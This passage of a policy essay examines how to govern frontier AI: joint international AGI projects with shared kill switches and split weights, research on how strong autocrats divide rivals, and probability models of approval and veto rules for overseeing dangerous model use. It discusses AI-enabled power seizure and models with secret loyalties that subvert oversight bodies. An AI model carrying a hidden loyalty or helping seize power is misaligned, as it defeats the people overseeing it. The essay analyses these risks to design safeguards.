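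Belfield's more centralised option is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one technology company or one state.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for a joint project. It tentatively ranks such a project above the alternatives, but states that the note is work in progress and that many of its details are probably wrong.

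| Alternative | What a joint project would improve | What it might worsen |
|---|---|---|
| A project of the US government alone | Limits on any one country's power; legitimacy; possibly a larger lead | Bureaucracy; security, with more parties involved |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; more government help with security | Concentration of power; innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | Feasibility; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no Security Council deadlock | Legitimacy; the chance of including China |

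The plan borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded to own the global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. The nine founders of the AI version would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train very large models outside it.

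The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would go on sale. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need the support of five other founders to pass one.

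This balance depends on the founders' separate consent. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent of the votes, and could reach two-thirds alone. Yet the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' consent.

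Votes would matter little if the United States seized the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. The plan therefore gives every founder's leaders access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the cooperation of at least six.

### If the project became a government

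A joint project could end up governing far more than AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that researchers can make AI obey its developers and that AI then improves itself very quickly. Under those assumptions, the board of the first project to build AGI would decide how the AI behaves. If that AI soon became far more capable than any other, the project might automate most of the economy, raise its own army and disarm other states. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

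Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach this position, since its own government could take it over. Other countries would threaten a single country's project with war or cuts to its chip supply. A coalition would face fewer such threats because many of the countries able to make them would be members. Although allied participation makes it harder for one member to seize control of the project, it also makes the project harder for outsiders to resist.

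Forethought still concludes that the possibility of world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a company or a single state, because members could oppose a partner that turned authoritarian. It adds that the founding agreement should be temporary, since nobody yet knows how to design such a government. It also recommends fixing voting weights so that a country could not gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, but those assurances would be worth little unless something still compelled the coalition to honour them.

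### Official proposals in late 2026

Governments have proposed common rules, but none of the main official initiatives would put development in a single project. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. He called existing protections fragmented. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wants states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor.

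A week later the Prime Minister's Office set out Burnham's plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AI should serve public purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

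Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces AI legislation at home. If the talks drag on, Britain could have neither. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The United States has so far taken a lighter approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

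The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, in return for access to markets. This could enforce common rules without a world regulator, because a developer that moved to a lax country would still have to meet the standards of its customers' countries. It would address the problem of weak regulators but do little about theft or a government that misused AI at home.

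### Keeping a single authority accountable

The main objection to a single project is that a spy, a disloyal executive or an ambitious president seeking power would need to capture only one organisation, and its failure would affect everyone who depended on it. Asawa and Gonzalez make a similar complaint in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* about restricting frontier AI to a few firms, and it applies more strongly to a monopoly. Davidson and Hadshar ask what, concretely, would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. They had seen no plan that answered this well enough.

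Supporters can reply that three things would restrain the project: oversight by legislatures and courts, control shared with allies, and legal limits on what it may do. Each works only if somebody can enforce it against the people in charge. A legislature can stop the project's growth if it must approve each increase in budget and chips, but it has little power over the project if it only receives annual reports. A court needs staff at the data centres who will obey its orders rather than the director's. Allies need control over something the project cannot quickly replace, such as part of the weights or the machines that make its chips.

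Overseers also need their own expertise. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail if only the laboratories understand frontier AI, and propose well-funded public-interest institutions that do frontier research and advise policymakers. They wrote in June 2026, just after the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, a decision whose safety benefits they considered debatable. The episode shows that a government can already overrule a private developer without owning it, but that the power to intervene does not guarantee good judgement. If one project absorbed all the experts, its overseers would have to rely on its own account of what its models could do.

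The public also needs some say, because a government could use a nominally accountable project against its opponents. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both laboratories and governments. The assembly would be harder for one ruler to fill with loyalists, but it would still need someone to carry out its decisions.

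All these restraints would have to keep working after the project succeeded. By then, its AI might replace the staff who could refuse an order, design chips so that the project no longer needed its allies to supply them, and outwit its auditors. Forethought's draft treaty would replace the interim arrangement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. That deadline would bind the project only if legislatures, courts and allies could still shut the project down at that point.

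## The case that strong rulers benefit from divided rivals

Many autocrats tolerate rivals, and some choose rules that let more of them compete. A ruler who expects to win anyway may be safer facing six small parties that distrust one another than one large party with an agreed leader. Supporters of divided control and of a single authority both tend to picture a tyrant instead as someone who wants no rivals.

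Political scientists have looked for a preference for divided rivals in the voting rules of electoral autocracies, regimes whose multiparty elections are not free and fair. Rulers there can harass candidates, control the news or falsify the count, but they still learn from elections where they are popular and whether their opponents can work together. They can also rewrite the voting rules more easily than democratic leaders can. *The Choice of Electoral Systems in Electoral Autocracies* (Chang and Higashijima, 2021) counts 90 changes to voting rules in such regimes between 1949 and 2009. Of these, 52 made the rules more proportional, which is puzzling because proportional rules usually give the largest party fewer seats. Chang and Higashijima argue that strong autocrats can give up some seats in return for a divided opposition, while weak autocrats need every seat they can get.

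### How voting rules affect opposition unity

In a single-member district, voters elect one representative, and everyone who backed a losing candidate goes unrepresented. Under proportional representation, each district elects several representatives, and parties receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Switching to proportional rules narrows the gap between a party's share of the votes and its share of the seats, according to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago.

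Suppose that in every district the ruling party has 40 percent of the vote and two opposition parties have 35 and 25 percent. With single-member districts, the ruling party wins every seat. If the opposition parties agreed on joint candidates and kept all their voters, they would win every seat with 60 percent of the vote. That gives them a strong reason to cooperate despite their differences.

Now suppose the whole country forms one proportional district with 100 seats. The three parties win 40, 35 and 25 seats. A joint opposition list would win 60, the same total the two opposition parties win separately. An alliance would gain them no seats, one leader would have to accept second place, and some voters might dislike the new partner.

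The ruler in this example would be foolish to choose proportional rules, because he would lose his majority. But a ruler with 70 percent of the vote might win all 100 seats under single-member districts and 70 under proportional rules, and 70 are enough to pass almost any law. By choosing proportional rules, he gives up 30 seats he doesn't need, and his opponents lose their main reason to unite. Their disunity also helps him outside the legislature, because the same parties may later need to agree on a presidential candidate or lead a protest together.

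Opposition parties often fail to unite even when the rules reward it. Only one candidate can win a presidency, yet seven opposition candidates ran against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya in 1992, and he won with 37 percent of the vote. In South Korea's 1987 election, the opposition leaders Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam received 54 percent of the vote between them but lost to the regime's candidate, who had 36 percent. Kenya's opposition did unite behind Mwai Kibaki in 2002, and he won.

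*Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections* (Gandhi, 2008) attributes the failures to candidates' distrust of one another's promises. A candidate who stands aside is usually offered an important ministry, but a president who can choose the cabinet, dissolve the legislature and declare a state of emergency can break that promise after the election. Gandhi's analysis of presidential elections in non-democracies from 1946 to 2002 offers some support. Alliances were less likely where the constitution gave the president great powers. They were also less likely where the parties expected the regime to step down if it lost, presumably because the presidency was then attainable. A ruler can therefore benefit from divided opponents without having divided them, because they do not trust one another with his office.

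### Why rich and poor rulers choose differently

Autocrats have to worry about their own ministers and generals as well as the public. Chang and Higashijima start from the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that insiders like these force out more than two-thirds of dictators. A ruler who cannot keep the insiders loyal may lose power before a divided opposition can help him.

A ruler with little money has to reward insiders with something else, such as a seat in the legislature. In Kyrgyzstan, a seat brought immunity from prosecution, influence over laws and protection for the member's property. Single-member districts give the ruling party more seats to hand out, and the ruler can draw the boundaries to win even more. These elections also cost him less, because he can concentrate his spending on close districts.

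A rich ruler can pay insiders directly and pay the police and army well enough to keep them obedient, so he has less need for extra seats and can turn his attention to the public. Proportional rules keep the existing opposition parties apart. They also offer new challengers a chance at a few seats, which makes running for office more attractive than rebelling. Turnout tends to rise because fewer votes are wasted, and a big victory on a high turnout discourages potential challengers.

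The same rules are dangerous for a weak ruler because they reveal how little support he has. In Madagascar, Albert Zafy's side failed to win a majority in the 1993 legislative election, which used proportional rules. This encouraged the opposition, which defeated him in the presidential election three years later.

Chang and Higashijima argue that wealth lengthens a ruler's time horizon, which is why a rich ruler does not keep both the seat bonus and the oil money. A ruler who expects to lose office soon will take what he can, but one who expects to rule for decades gains more by spending money to keep the public quiet. This is plausible, but it makes the theory depend on rulers' expectations, which nobody can observe directly.

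### The evidence from 90 autocracies

Chang and Higashijima tested the theory on 90 electoral autocracies between 1949 and 2009. They measured voting rules by the effective electoral threshold, the share of the vote at which a party has at least an even chance of winning representation:

threshold = 75% / (*M* + 1)

Here *M* is the average number of seats per district. With one seat, the threshold is 75 / 2, or 37.5 percent. With ten it is about 6.8 percent, and with 100 about 0.74 percent. Singapore was at the top of this range from 1968 to 1991, and Iraq was at the bottom in 2005. Many proportional systems also set a legal minimum share of the vote for winning any seats. Where that minimum was higher than the formula's result, Chang and Higashijima used it instead.

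The study measured a ruler's strength by the value of the country's oil and gas production per person. Its main statistical model compares each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the result. The model also controls for the previous year's threshold, worldwide changes from year to year, protests, civil war, the age of the regime, trade, population, and the voting rules and democracies in the surrounding region. An extra $1,000 of oil and gas income per person was associated with a threshold 0.253 percentage points lower, meaning slightly more proportional rules.

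That estimate is small next to the difference between the two kinds of election. A rise in oil and gas income of one standard deviation, or 2,400 dollars per person, corresponds to a threshold about 0.6 points lower, while going from one seat per district to two lowers it by 12.5 points. But rulers seldom change their voting rules, and the changes they do make are usually large, so the 0.253 is an average over many years without changes and a few with large ones. Because each year's threshold depends partly on the previous year's, a lasting rise in income would have a larger effect over time than in its first year. The figure is better evidence that oil wealth and proportional rules go together than a guide to what any particular ruler will do.

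Chang and Higashijima also tested several steps of the argument separately. In their data, more majoritarian rules gave ruling parties a larger seat bonus. Under more proportional rules, turnout was higher and opposition parties formed fewer alliances before elections. Ruling parties won larger victories where there was more oil wealth. Autocracies with few resources had more coup attempts, which fits the claim that their rulers have most to fear from insiders. The result on alliances matters most here because it concerns whether opponents cooperate, not just how many there are.

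To check that voting rules were not influencing oil income, they repeated the analysis using known oil reserves instead. This check works only if reserves affect voting rules through income alone. But foreign governments may treat a country with large reserves more gently, which could strengthen its ruler regardless of oil income.

### Why oil is an imperfect measure of strength

Oil is a sensible measure of a ruler's strength because a government can collect oil money without its citizens' cooperation. Chang and Higashijima accept that rulers can also draw strength from other sources, such as a claim to legitimacy. But a large share of the countries in their sample produced no oil, so the rulers of those countries all get the same score, whether they had a feared police force and a disciplined party or neither.

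Singapore has no oil, so by this measure its government was poor and should have needed the seat bonus. Between 1968 and 1991 the ruling People's Action Party did use single-member districts, and it won 98 percent of the seats with 70 percent of the vote. With that much support, it could easily have kept its majority under proportional rules. Either oil income failed to capture the party's strength, or a strong ruling party chose to keep a bonus it did not need, which counts against the theory.

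Income per person also leaves out who controls the money. A president can use oil revenue to buy loyalty across the country if it passes through a state company that answers to him, but regional bosses who controlled the same revenue could use it to fund his opponents.

### Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are neighbours that left the Soviet Union in 1991. Both inherited single-member districts, had similar ethnic diversity and relied heavily on personal patronage. Both then moved to mixed systems in which single-member districts still filled most seats. Chang and Higashijima compare them because their rulers later made opposite choices.

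In Kazakhstan, President Nursultan Nazarbaev brought oil and gas under a national company, Kazakh Oil. World oil prices rose quickly from 1999, and the economy grew by almost 10 percent a year until 2007. Social spending rose from about $199 per person in 2001 to $505 in 2007. Spending on the army and internal security rose from about $26 per person in 1994 to $112 in 2004.

The mixed system had favored the ruling side. In 1999 it won 80.6 percent of the seats with 61.7 percent of the vote, while the Communist Party, the main opposition, won 3.9 percent of the seats with 17.7 percent of the vote. In 2004 the Communists and another opposition party, the Democratic Choice of Kazakhstan, formed a bloc to coordinate their campaigns. In June 2007 Nazarbaev introduced a fully proportional system with one national district, which he presented as "a real reflection of the distribution of political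 forces". The opposition parties failed to unite for that year's election, and the ruling side's seat bonus shrank to about half its earlier size.

| Kazakh election | How voters filled most seats | Ruling parties' list vote | Opposition's list vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Single-member districts | 61% | 17.7% | 62.5% |
| 2004 | Single-member districts | 79.1% | 15.4% | 54.3% |
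| 2007 | National party lists | 88.4% | 4.5% | 68.4% |

These figures fit the theory, but some of them have other explanations. The opposition's vote was already falling before the rules changed, and serious internal quarrels broke out among the opposition parties before the 2007 election. Proportional rules may have removed a reason to settle those quarrels without causing them. The rise in turnout may also have come from threats and pay rises, which could bring people to the polls under any voting rules. A scholar at a Kazakh public university told Chang and Higashijima that public institutions pressed teachers, professors and doctors to vote for the ruling party, and sometimes threatened to dismiss them. Real wages in the public sector had also risen by 30 percent that year.

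President Askar Akaev of Kyrgyzstan had much less to spend. The country's main natural resource was the Kumtor gold mine, and gold income averaged about $37 per person during his rule. That was about 1 percent of national income per person, compared with 15 percent for natural resources in Kazakhstan. Akaev depended on regional politicians who had their own followings, and legislative seats were one of the few rewards he could offer them.

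In the 2000 election, opposition parties won 49.1 percent of the vote but only 10.5 percent of the seats. Parties and independents who supported the president held more than 85 percent of the seats. Akaev abolished the seats filled by proportional representation before the 2005 election, in which two ruling parties won 53 percent of the seats. Turnout in the second round fell to 51 percent, the lowest since the first election in 1995, and only 22 percent of citizens thought the election was fair.

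The change also encouraged Akaev's opponents to work together. The People's Movement of Kyrgyzstan, already a coalition, joined with three others, uniting leaders from the north and south of the country. Akaev lost power later that year. Weak rulers who seek the bonus run this risk, but his choice may still have been reasonable, because a ruler who could not pay the insiders might have fallen sooner without the extra seats.

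### Studies that complicate the claim

Golosov (2020), in *The five shades of grey*, finds a different pattern in Central Asia, comparing the party systems of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. He finds that the president's constitutional powers explain how fragmented a party system is, while voting rules are secondary and the harshness of the regime hardly matters. Presidents with either very weak or very strong formal powers prefer fragmented party systems, while those in between seek and get a few large parties.

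One plausible explanation is that the three kinds of president need different things from a legislature. A president with few powers is vulnerable to any party that wins a majority, so he is safer if no party has one. A president with enormous powers can govern without a majority and gains from keeping every other political group small. A president in between can achieve a good deal, but only with reliable votes in the legislature, which a large, disciplined ruling party provides.

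In *Strategic Electoral Reforms*, Bordel Gil nearly reverses the claim. He argues that strong autocrats are less likely than weak ones to propose proportional reforms, because weak rulers give in more easily when the opposition demands fairer representation. He tests this on 134 reforms in 117 countries and finds that a regime's strength greatly influences the rules it chooses. On this view, proportional reforms are often concessions that rulers would have preferred to avoid.

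These studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "strong".

| Study | What makes a ruler strong | Evidence | What strong rulers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Higashijima | Money, measured by oil and gas income | 90 autocracies, 1949–2009 | Proportional rules |
| Golosov | Powers under the constitution | Five Central Asian states | Fragmented party systems, as very weak rulers also do |
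| Bordel Gil | The strength of the regime | 134 reforms in 117 countries, 1979–2023 | Fewer proportional reforms |

A ruler can be strong in one sense and weak in another. A president might have vast oil revenue but need the legislature's approval for his budget, or have the legal power to dissolve the legislature but no money to pay the troops who would enforce the order. The studies also explain different outcomes. Chang and Higashijima explain the choice of voting rules, while Golosov explains the number and size of the parties that result.

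Proportional rules may not produce more parties in autocracies. They usually do in democracies, but in 37 autocracies that held elections between 1975 and 2010, they were associated with a lower effective number of parties, a count that weights each party by its size. This finding may not contradict the theory, because the count includes the ruling party as well as its opponents. If a ruling party has 60 percent and a single opponent has 40 percent, the effective number is about 1.9. If the ruling party has 85 percent and three opponents have 5 percent each, it is about 1.4, even though the opposition is split among three parties. Strong rulers who chose proportional rules and won by huge margins could produce this result.

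Legal vote minimums for winning seats can also reduce the number of parties. If a party needs 7 percent of the national vote to win any seats, five opposition parties with 5 percent each would win none. If they ran as one party, they would win about a quarter of the seats. Such a rule gives the opposition a strong reason to unite, so proportional elections under it help the ruler only if something else keeps his opponents apart.

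The law can keep rivals apart directly. In *Lipstick on crocodile*, Golosov writes that an autocrat needs an election that looks democratic but has a predetermined result, without letting the opposition use the campaign to gain support. Russia achieved this in several ways by manipulating its party system. PONARS Eurasia's *Beyond United Russia* reports that twenty parties competed in the October 2012 regional elections after the government changed the rules on registering parties. But the new rules barred parties from forming electoral blocs, which had been an important way for small parties to gain influence. The ruling party, United Russia, won all five contests for governor.

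The Russian government wanted its own side united. Riddle's *Fortress plan* describes how in the 2000s it set out to bring independent regional politicians under central control. It abolished direct elections for governors, removed governors from the upper house of parliament and replaced the remaining single-member districts in the lower house with party lists. A local politician with a loyal following can win a single-member district without much help from the capital, but he can win a seat from a party list only if the party's leaders put his name on it. Proportional rules can therefore discipline a ruling party while removing the opposition's reason to unite.

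Some reforms may be mainly intended to strengthen the ruling party. *Shoring up power* (Gandhi, Heller and Reuter 2022) treats electoral reform as a way to consolidate authoritarian rule, and Gandhi listed an earlier version of the paper as "Strengthening Regime Parties via Electoral Reform". If that is the aim, adopting proportional rules doesn't prove that a ruler was trying to split his rivals. He might also want rules that reflect votes accurately so that he can learn how popular he is.

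Which parties one counts also matters. *The party systems of Central Asia* distinguishes presidential parties, which often dominate, from "proto-opposition" parties, and notes that several pro-government parties took the Communist Party's place after independence. A legislature with five parties that all support the president is fragmented, but it has no opposition to be divided.

### Whether division keeps rulers in power

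In *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions*, Skigin and Pérez-Liñán (2025) argue that admitting more parties to the legislature protects a regime from revolt in the short run but makes a peaceful transition to democracy more likely later.

The argument uses a simple model of a ruling party and a group of democratic parties, all of which want seats. Let *s*ᴱ be the share of seats the democratic parties would win in a free election, and *s*ᴬ the share the ruler grants them. Let *m* be the harm a revolt would do to the democratic parties and *r* the harm repression would do to the ruler, both measured in shares of seats. The democratic parties revolt if *s*ᴱ − *m* > *s*ᴬ, so the ruler can prevent a revolt by granting *s*ᴬ = *s*ᴱ − *m*. He prefers a free election if *s*ᴱ < *r* + *s*ᴬ. With that grant, he allows a free election when *r* > *m*, meaning repression would hurt him more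 than a revolt would hurt his opponents.

Suppose the democratic parties would win 60 percent of the seats in a free election. A revolt would lose them the equivalent of 20 percent of the seats, and repression would lose the ruler the equivalent of 10 percent. To prevent a revolt, he grants them 40 percent and keeps 60. After subtracting 10 for repression, he has the equivalent of 50, more than the 40 he would win in a free election. If a revolt later becomes easier and would lose the parties only 5, he has to grant them 55. That leaves him with 45, or 35 after repression, so he does better by allowing the free election. He made no mistake at either stage, but the larger concession made repression no longer worthwhile.

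Skigin and Pérez-Liñán test this on 584 years of authoritarian rule in 20 Latin American countries between 1945 and 2010. Regimes with more parties in the legislature were more likely to become democracies, and they conclude that other scholars have exaggerated how far a fragmented opposition obstructs change. They acknowledge, however, that having more parties reflects a weaker ruling party as well as a more fragmented opposition. In their model, the seats a ruler gives up endanger him however the other parties divide them. Nazarbaev's coalition won 88 percent of the vote under proportional rules, so he gave up few seats. The two findings are compatible if division helps a ruler who keeps an overwhelming share of seats and becomes risky once that share shrinks.

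### From parties to AI companies and regulators

These studies concern parties and elections, so applying them to AI companies, regulators and the owners of data centres requires judging which features carry over. The ruler's situation is the closest match. Chang and Higashijima borrow from Carles Boix and Milan Svolik the argument that a ruler needs fewer allies if the government can easily control and exploit the country's economy. Forethought's report on coups argues that AI could reduce the need for allies much further by doing the work of soldiers and officials. On this reasoning, a head of government who controlled a frontier model and enough chips to run it at scale would need fewer allies than one who had to rent both from a company, even if the second ruler's country had plenty of oil.

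Like opposition parties, AI developers also compete with one another. They compete for chips, staff and customers, so each stands to gain if another loses a government contract for refusing an illegal request. Data centre owners compete for tenants, and agencies compete for budgets and for authority over particular cases. In each group, a member that resists alone suffers all the losses, and its rivals may gain its business or powers.

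Companies and agencies all depend to some degree on favours that a government can grant or withhold one at a time. Companies need contracts, export licences and permission to build data centres, while agencies need money and appointments. A ruler can reward whichever company or agency cooperates first and leave the others to worry about being last. He may also be able to obstruct an alliance by law, as Russia did when it barred electoral blocs. Competition law already limits agreements between rival companies, and a hostile government could try to use it against companies that jointly refused an order.

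Gandhi's explanation of why opposition candidates fail to unite may also apply to AI developers. Companies that combined against a ruler would each have to trust the others not to make a separate deal. If such a deal would give one company a decisive lead in AI, its promise to share that lead afterwards would be worth little, because nobody could enforce the promise against a company so far ahead.

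The specific finding about proportional representation, however, has no counterpart in AI policy. Voting rules affect alliances because they fix in advance how many seats a party's votes will earn, alone or in partnership, but no rule turns a company's share of the world's chips into a share of political power. Only the more general idea carries over, that a secure ruler may give up something he can spare to keep his opponents from uniting.

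Genuine opposition parties also want to replace the ruler. AI companies mostly want to sell their products, and regulators are part of the government. A company whose models control the army's drones has more in common with a general than with an opposition leader. The theory therefore suggests that the ruler would buy the company's loyalty before worrying about splitting the public. He would also have good reason to fear the company, since insiders bring down more dictators than anyone else does.

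Dividing AI developers would also hurt a ruler more than dividing opposition parties. He loses nothing when those parties are too small to be effective, but if he broke up his country's leading AI companies, each might have too few chips to keep up with foreign competitors, and his own army would have worse models. He also couldn't easily create new developers. Russia could get twenty parties onto the ballot by changing its registration rules, but a frontier developer needs enormous amounts of compute. Regulators are much easier to divide, because a law or a decree can split one agency's powers among several. A ruler who wanted to copy the strategy would probably start by dividing AI regulators and keep the most capable systems together under his own control.

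It therefore matters whether a proposed division covers the ruler's own holdings. Forethought's proposals for buying and commanding autonomous weapons cover those holdings, so they would divide what an autocrat would want to keep whole. A plan that gave the president's office the best model and spread weaker ones among a dozen companies, courts and agencies would look more like Russia in 2012, where one party won against many competitors.

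Some AI bodies may also need allies less than small parties do. A party with 5 percent of the vote can achieve very little by itself, but a developer that found a secret loyalty in the army's AI could publish the evidence without asking its competitors, and a judge could forbid an unlawful use of the system without waiting for other agencies to agree. Distrust among the bodies would do less harm in those cases. It would do much more harm if stopping a ruler required every company with a frontier model to cut him off at once, because he would then need to win over only one of them.

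## When overseers can act alone and when they need each other

Dividing authority restrains a ruler who needs the consent of other bodies to act, because any one of them can block him alone. It favours a ruler who can act until the other bodies combine to stop him, because he only has to keep some of them from joining. The same bodies, equally well staffed and equally brave, can therefore be a much weaker safeguard under the second rule.

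Suppose a government has a frontier model that can break into almost any computer network. Under one rule, the weights stay locked until a court, a legislative committee, the developer, an inspectorate and the army's legal office all agree to a particular use. Under another, the president's office already runs the model, and those five bodies can shut it down only by acting together. If the five disagree, the model stays locked under the first rule, but the president can keep using it under the second.

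### Approving a dangerous use

A simple calculation shows how much the rule matters. We assume that someone who wants to misuse the model has a 10 percent chance of capturing each of the five bodies, and that capturing one makes it no easier to capture another. A captured body serves the person or firm it should restrain. Captured bodies approve the misuse and honest ones refuse. The numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

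Suppose each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of approving a misuse of AI. If any one of them can authorise it alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is about four times the risk with a single body that has sole authority. Similarly, if five developers have models good enough to help a head of government seize power, he needs only one of them to agree.

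If three bodies must approve, the misuse succeeds when somebody has captured three, four or all five of them:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

If all five must approve, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That is too low to believe, because it relies entirely on the assumption that the captures are independent.

Suppose instead that one president appoints the heads of all five bodies, and there is a 5 percent chance that he fills every post with loyalists, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. The probability of misuse rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or 0.058, if three of the five must approve, and to about 0.05 if all five must. Going from three approvals to five, which made misuse hundreds of times less likely before, now reduces the risk by only about 14 percent. Requiring twenty approvals would not bring it below 5 percent if the same president filled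 all twenty posts.

A shared AI supplier could have the same effect if all five bodies used its model to assess requests and the model had a secret loyalty. The bodies would have few suppliers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs.

Requiring more approvals also blocks more legitimate requests, because honest bodies make mistakes. If each of five bodies independently refuses one legitimate request in ten, a unanimity rule lets through 0.9⁵ of them, or 59 percent.

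| Approvals needed, out of five | Misuse succeeds, separate captures only | Misuse succeeds, with the shared appointing power | Legitimate requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.41 | 0.44 | Almost all |
| Three | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 99% |
| Five | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 59% |

When the same authority appoints all five bodies, requiring five approvals instead of three lowers the risk of misuse by less than one percentage point and blocks another 40 percent of legitimate requests. It would be far better to keep the three-of-five rule and have different people appoint the bodies. Unanimity is more attractive when the bodies are easier to capture. If each had a 30 percent chance of being captured independently of the others, misuse would succeed 16 percent of the time under the three-of-five rule and 0.2 percent of the time under unanimity.

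These figures apply when the wrongdoer is outside the five bodies. If the president's office is one of the five, it will approve its own misuse and need only two of the other four to agree. The probability of misuse under the three-of-five rule is then 0.052, about six times the earlier figure, even without a shared appointing power.

The rule can also give one body more power than the others, even when each has one vote. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) proposes looking at the smallest groups that can approve a proposal on their own. Power is concentrated when the same members keep appearing in those groups. If any three of five bodies can approve, there are ten such groups and each body belongs to six. If the president's office must be among the three, there are six groups, and the office belongs to all of them while every other body belongs to three. The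 office could block any proposal, including one to end its own use of the model.

### When well-meaning bodies act alone

A rule that lets anyone act alone is dangerous even if nobody has bad intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider several people who can each take an action that would seriously affect the rest. Even if they all want only what is best for everyone, the action will happen more often than it should if each person acts on their own judgement. The philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

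Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains the curse by comparing it to a well-known problem with auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one who overestimates the most tends to win and pay too much. His other example is cooling the planet by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere, which most cities could afford to do. If every city decided for itself, one would almost certainly go ahead, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

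The calculation for capture also applies to honest mistakes. Suppose five developers have models that would be harmful to publish, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent. Unlike with joint approval, shared influences reduce the danger. If all five relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the chance would fall towards 10 percent.

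Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people who can each act alone from doing so. Armstrong notes that the reverse holds when any one party can block a project. Each party should then raise its estimate of the project's benefits, because the most pessimistic one decides the outcome. A body with a veto over a frontier model should therefore be a little slower to use that veto than its own judgement suggests, provided it believes the other bodies are honest.

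Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks institutions often make the curse manageable. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes the principle of conformity and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support it. The two sides may have different actions in mind. Publishing the weights of a model that can design biological weapons is irreversible, and one mistaken developer could harm everybody. An auditor who mistakenly reports a secret loyalty in the army's AI causes embarrassment and perhaps an expensive inspection.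 The case for conformity is therefore strong for the developer but weak for the auditor. Making the auditor wait for colleagues to agree would mostly help whoever had installed the loyalty.

### Stopping a ruler who is already acting

Now suppose that a president is already misusing the model, and each of the five bodies has a 70 percent chance of resisting. If any one of them can order a halt, the president escapes only if all five give in. The halt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998. If four of the five must join, it succeeds with probability

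5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.53

A single body with full authority to order a halt would succeed 70 percent of the time. Splitting that authority among five bodies and requiring four to agree makes a halt less likely, which makes the president safer. The split works better than a single body only when each body has more than about an 87 percent chance of resisting, and at that level a single body would need little reinforcement.

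The rule also determines how many bodies the president has to win over. He must bribe or frighten all five if any one of them can stop him, but only two if stopping him takes four, and he can choose the two that are easiest to win over. This partly supports the case for one accountable authority, since an overseer that can act alone may do better than several that cannot. But a single authority offers no protection if the president has captured it.

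Even 0.53 is probably too high. The calculation assumes that each body decides independently, but a regulator who defies a president alone may lose her job and achieve nothing. If she doubts that three more bodies will join her, she has less reason to try, and they are weighing the same doubt about her. Three models from economics and political science describe how rulers exploit this doubt.

### Robbing one group and sparing the other

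*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats respect for citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, which is when citizens would act together against a violation. Acting together is difficult because violations rarely hurt everyone equally.

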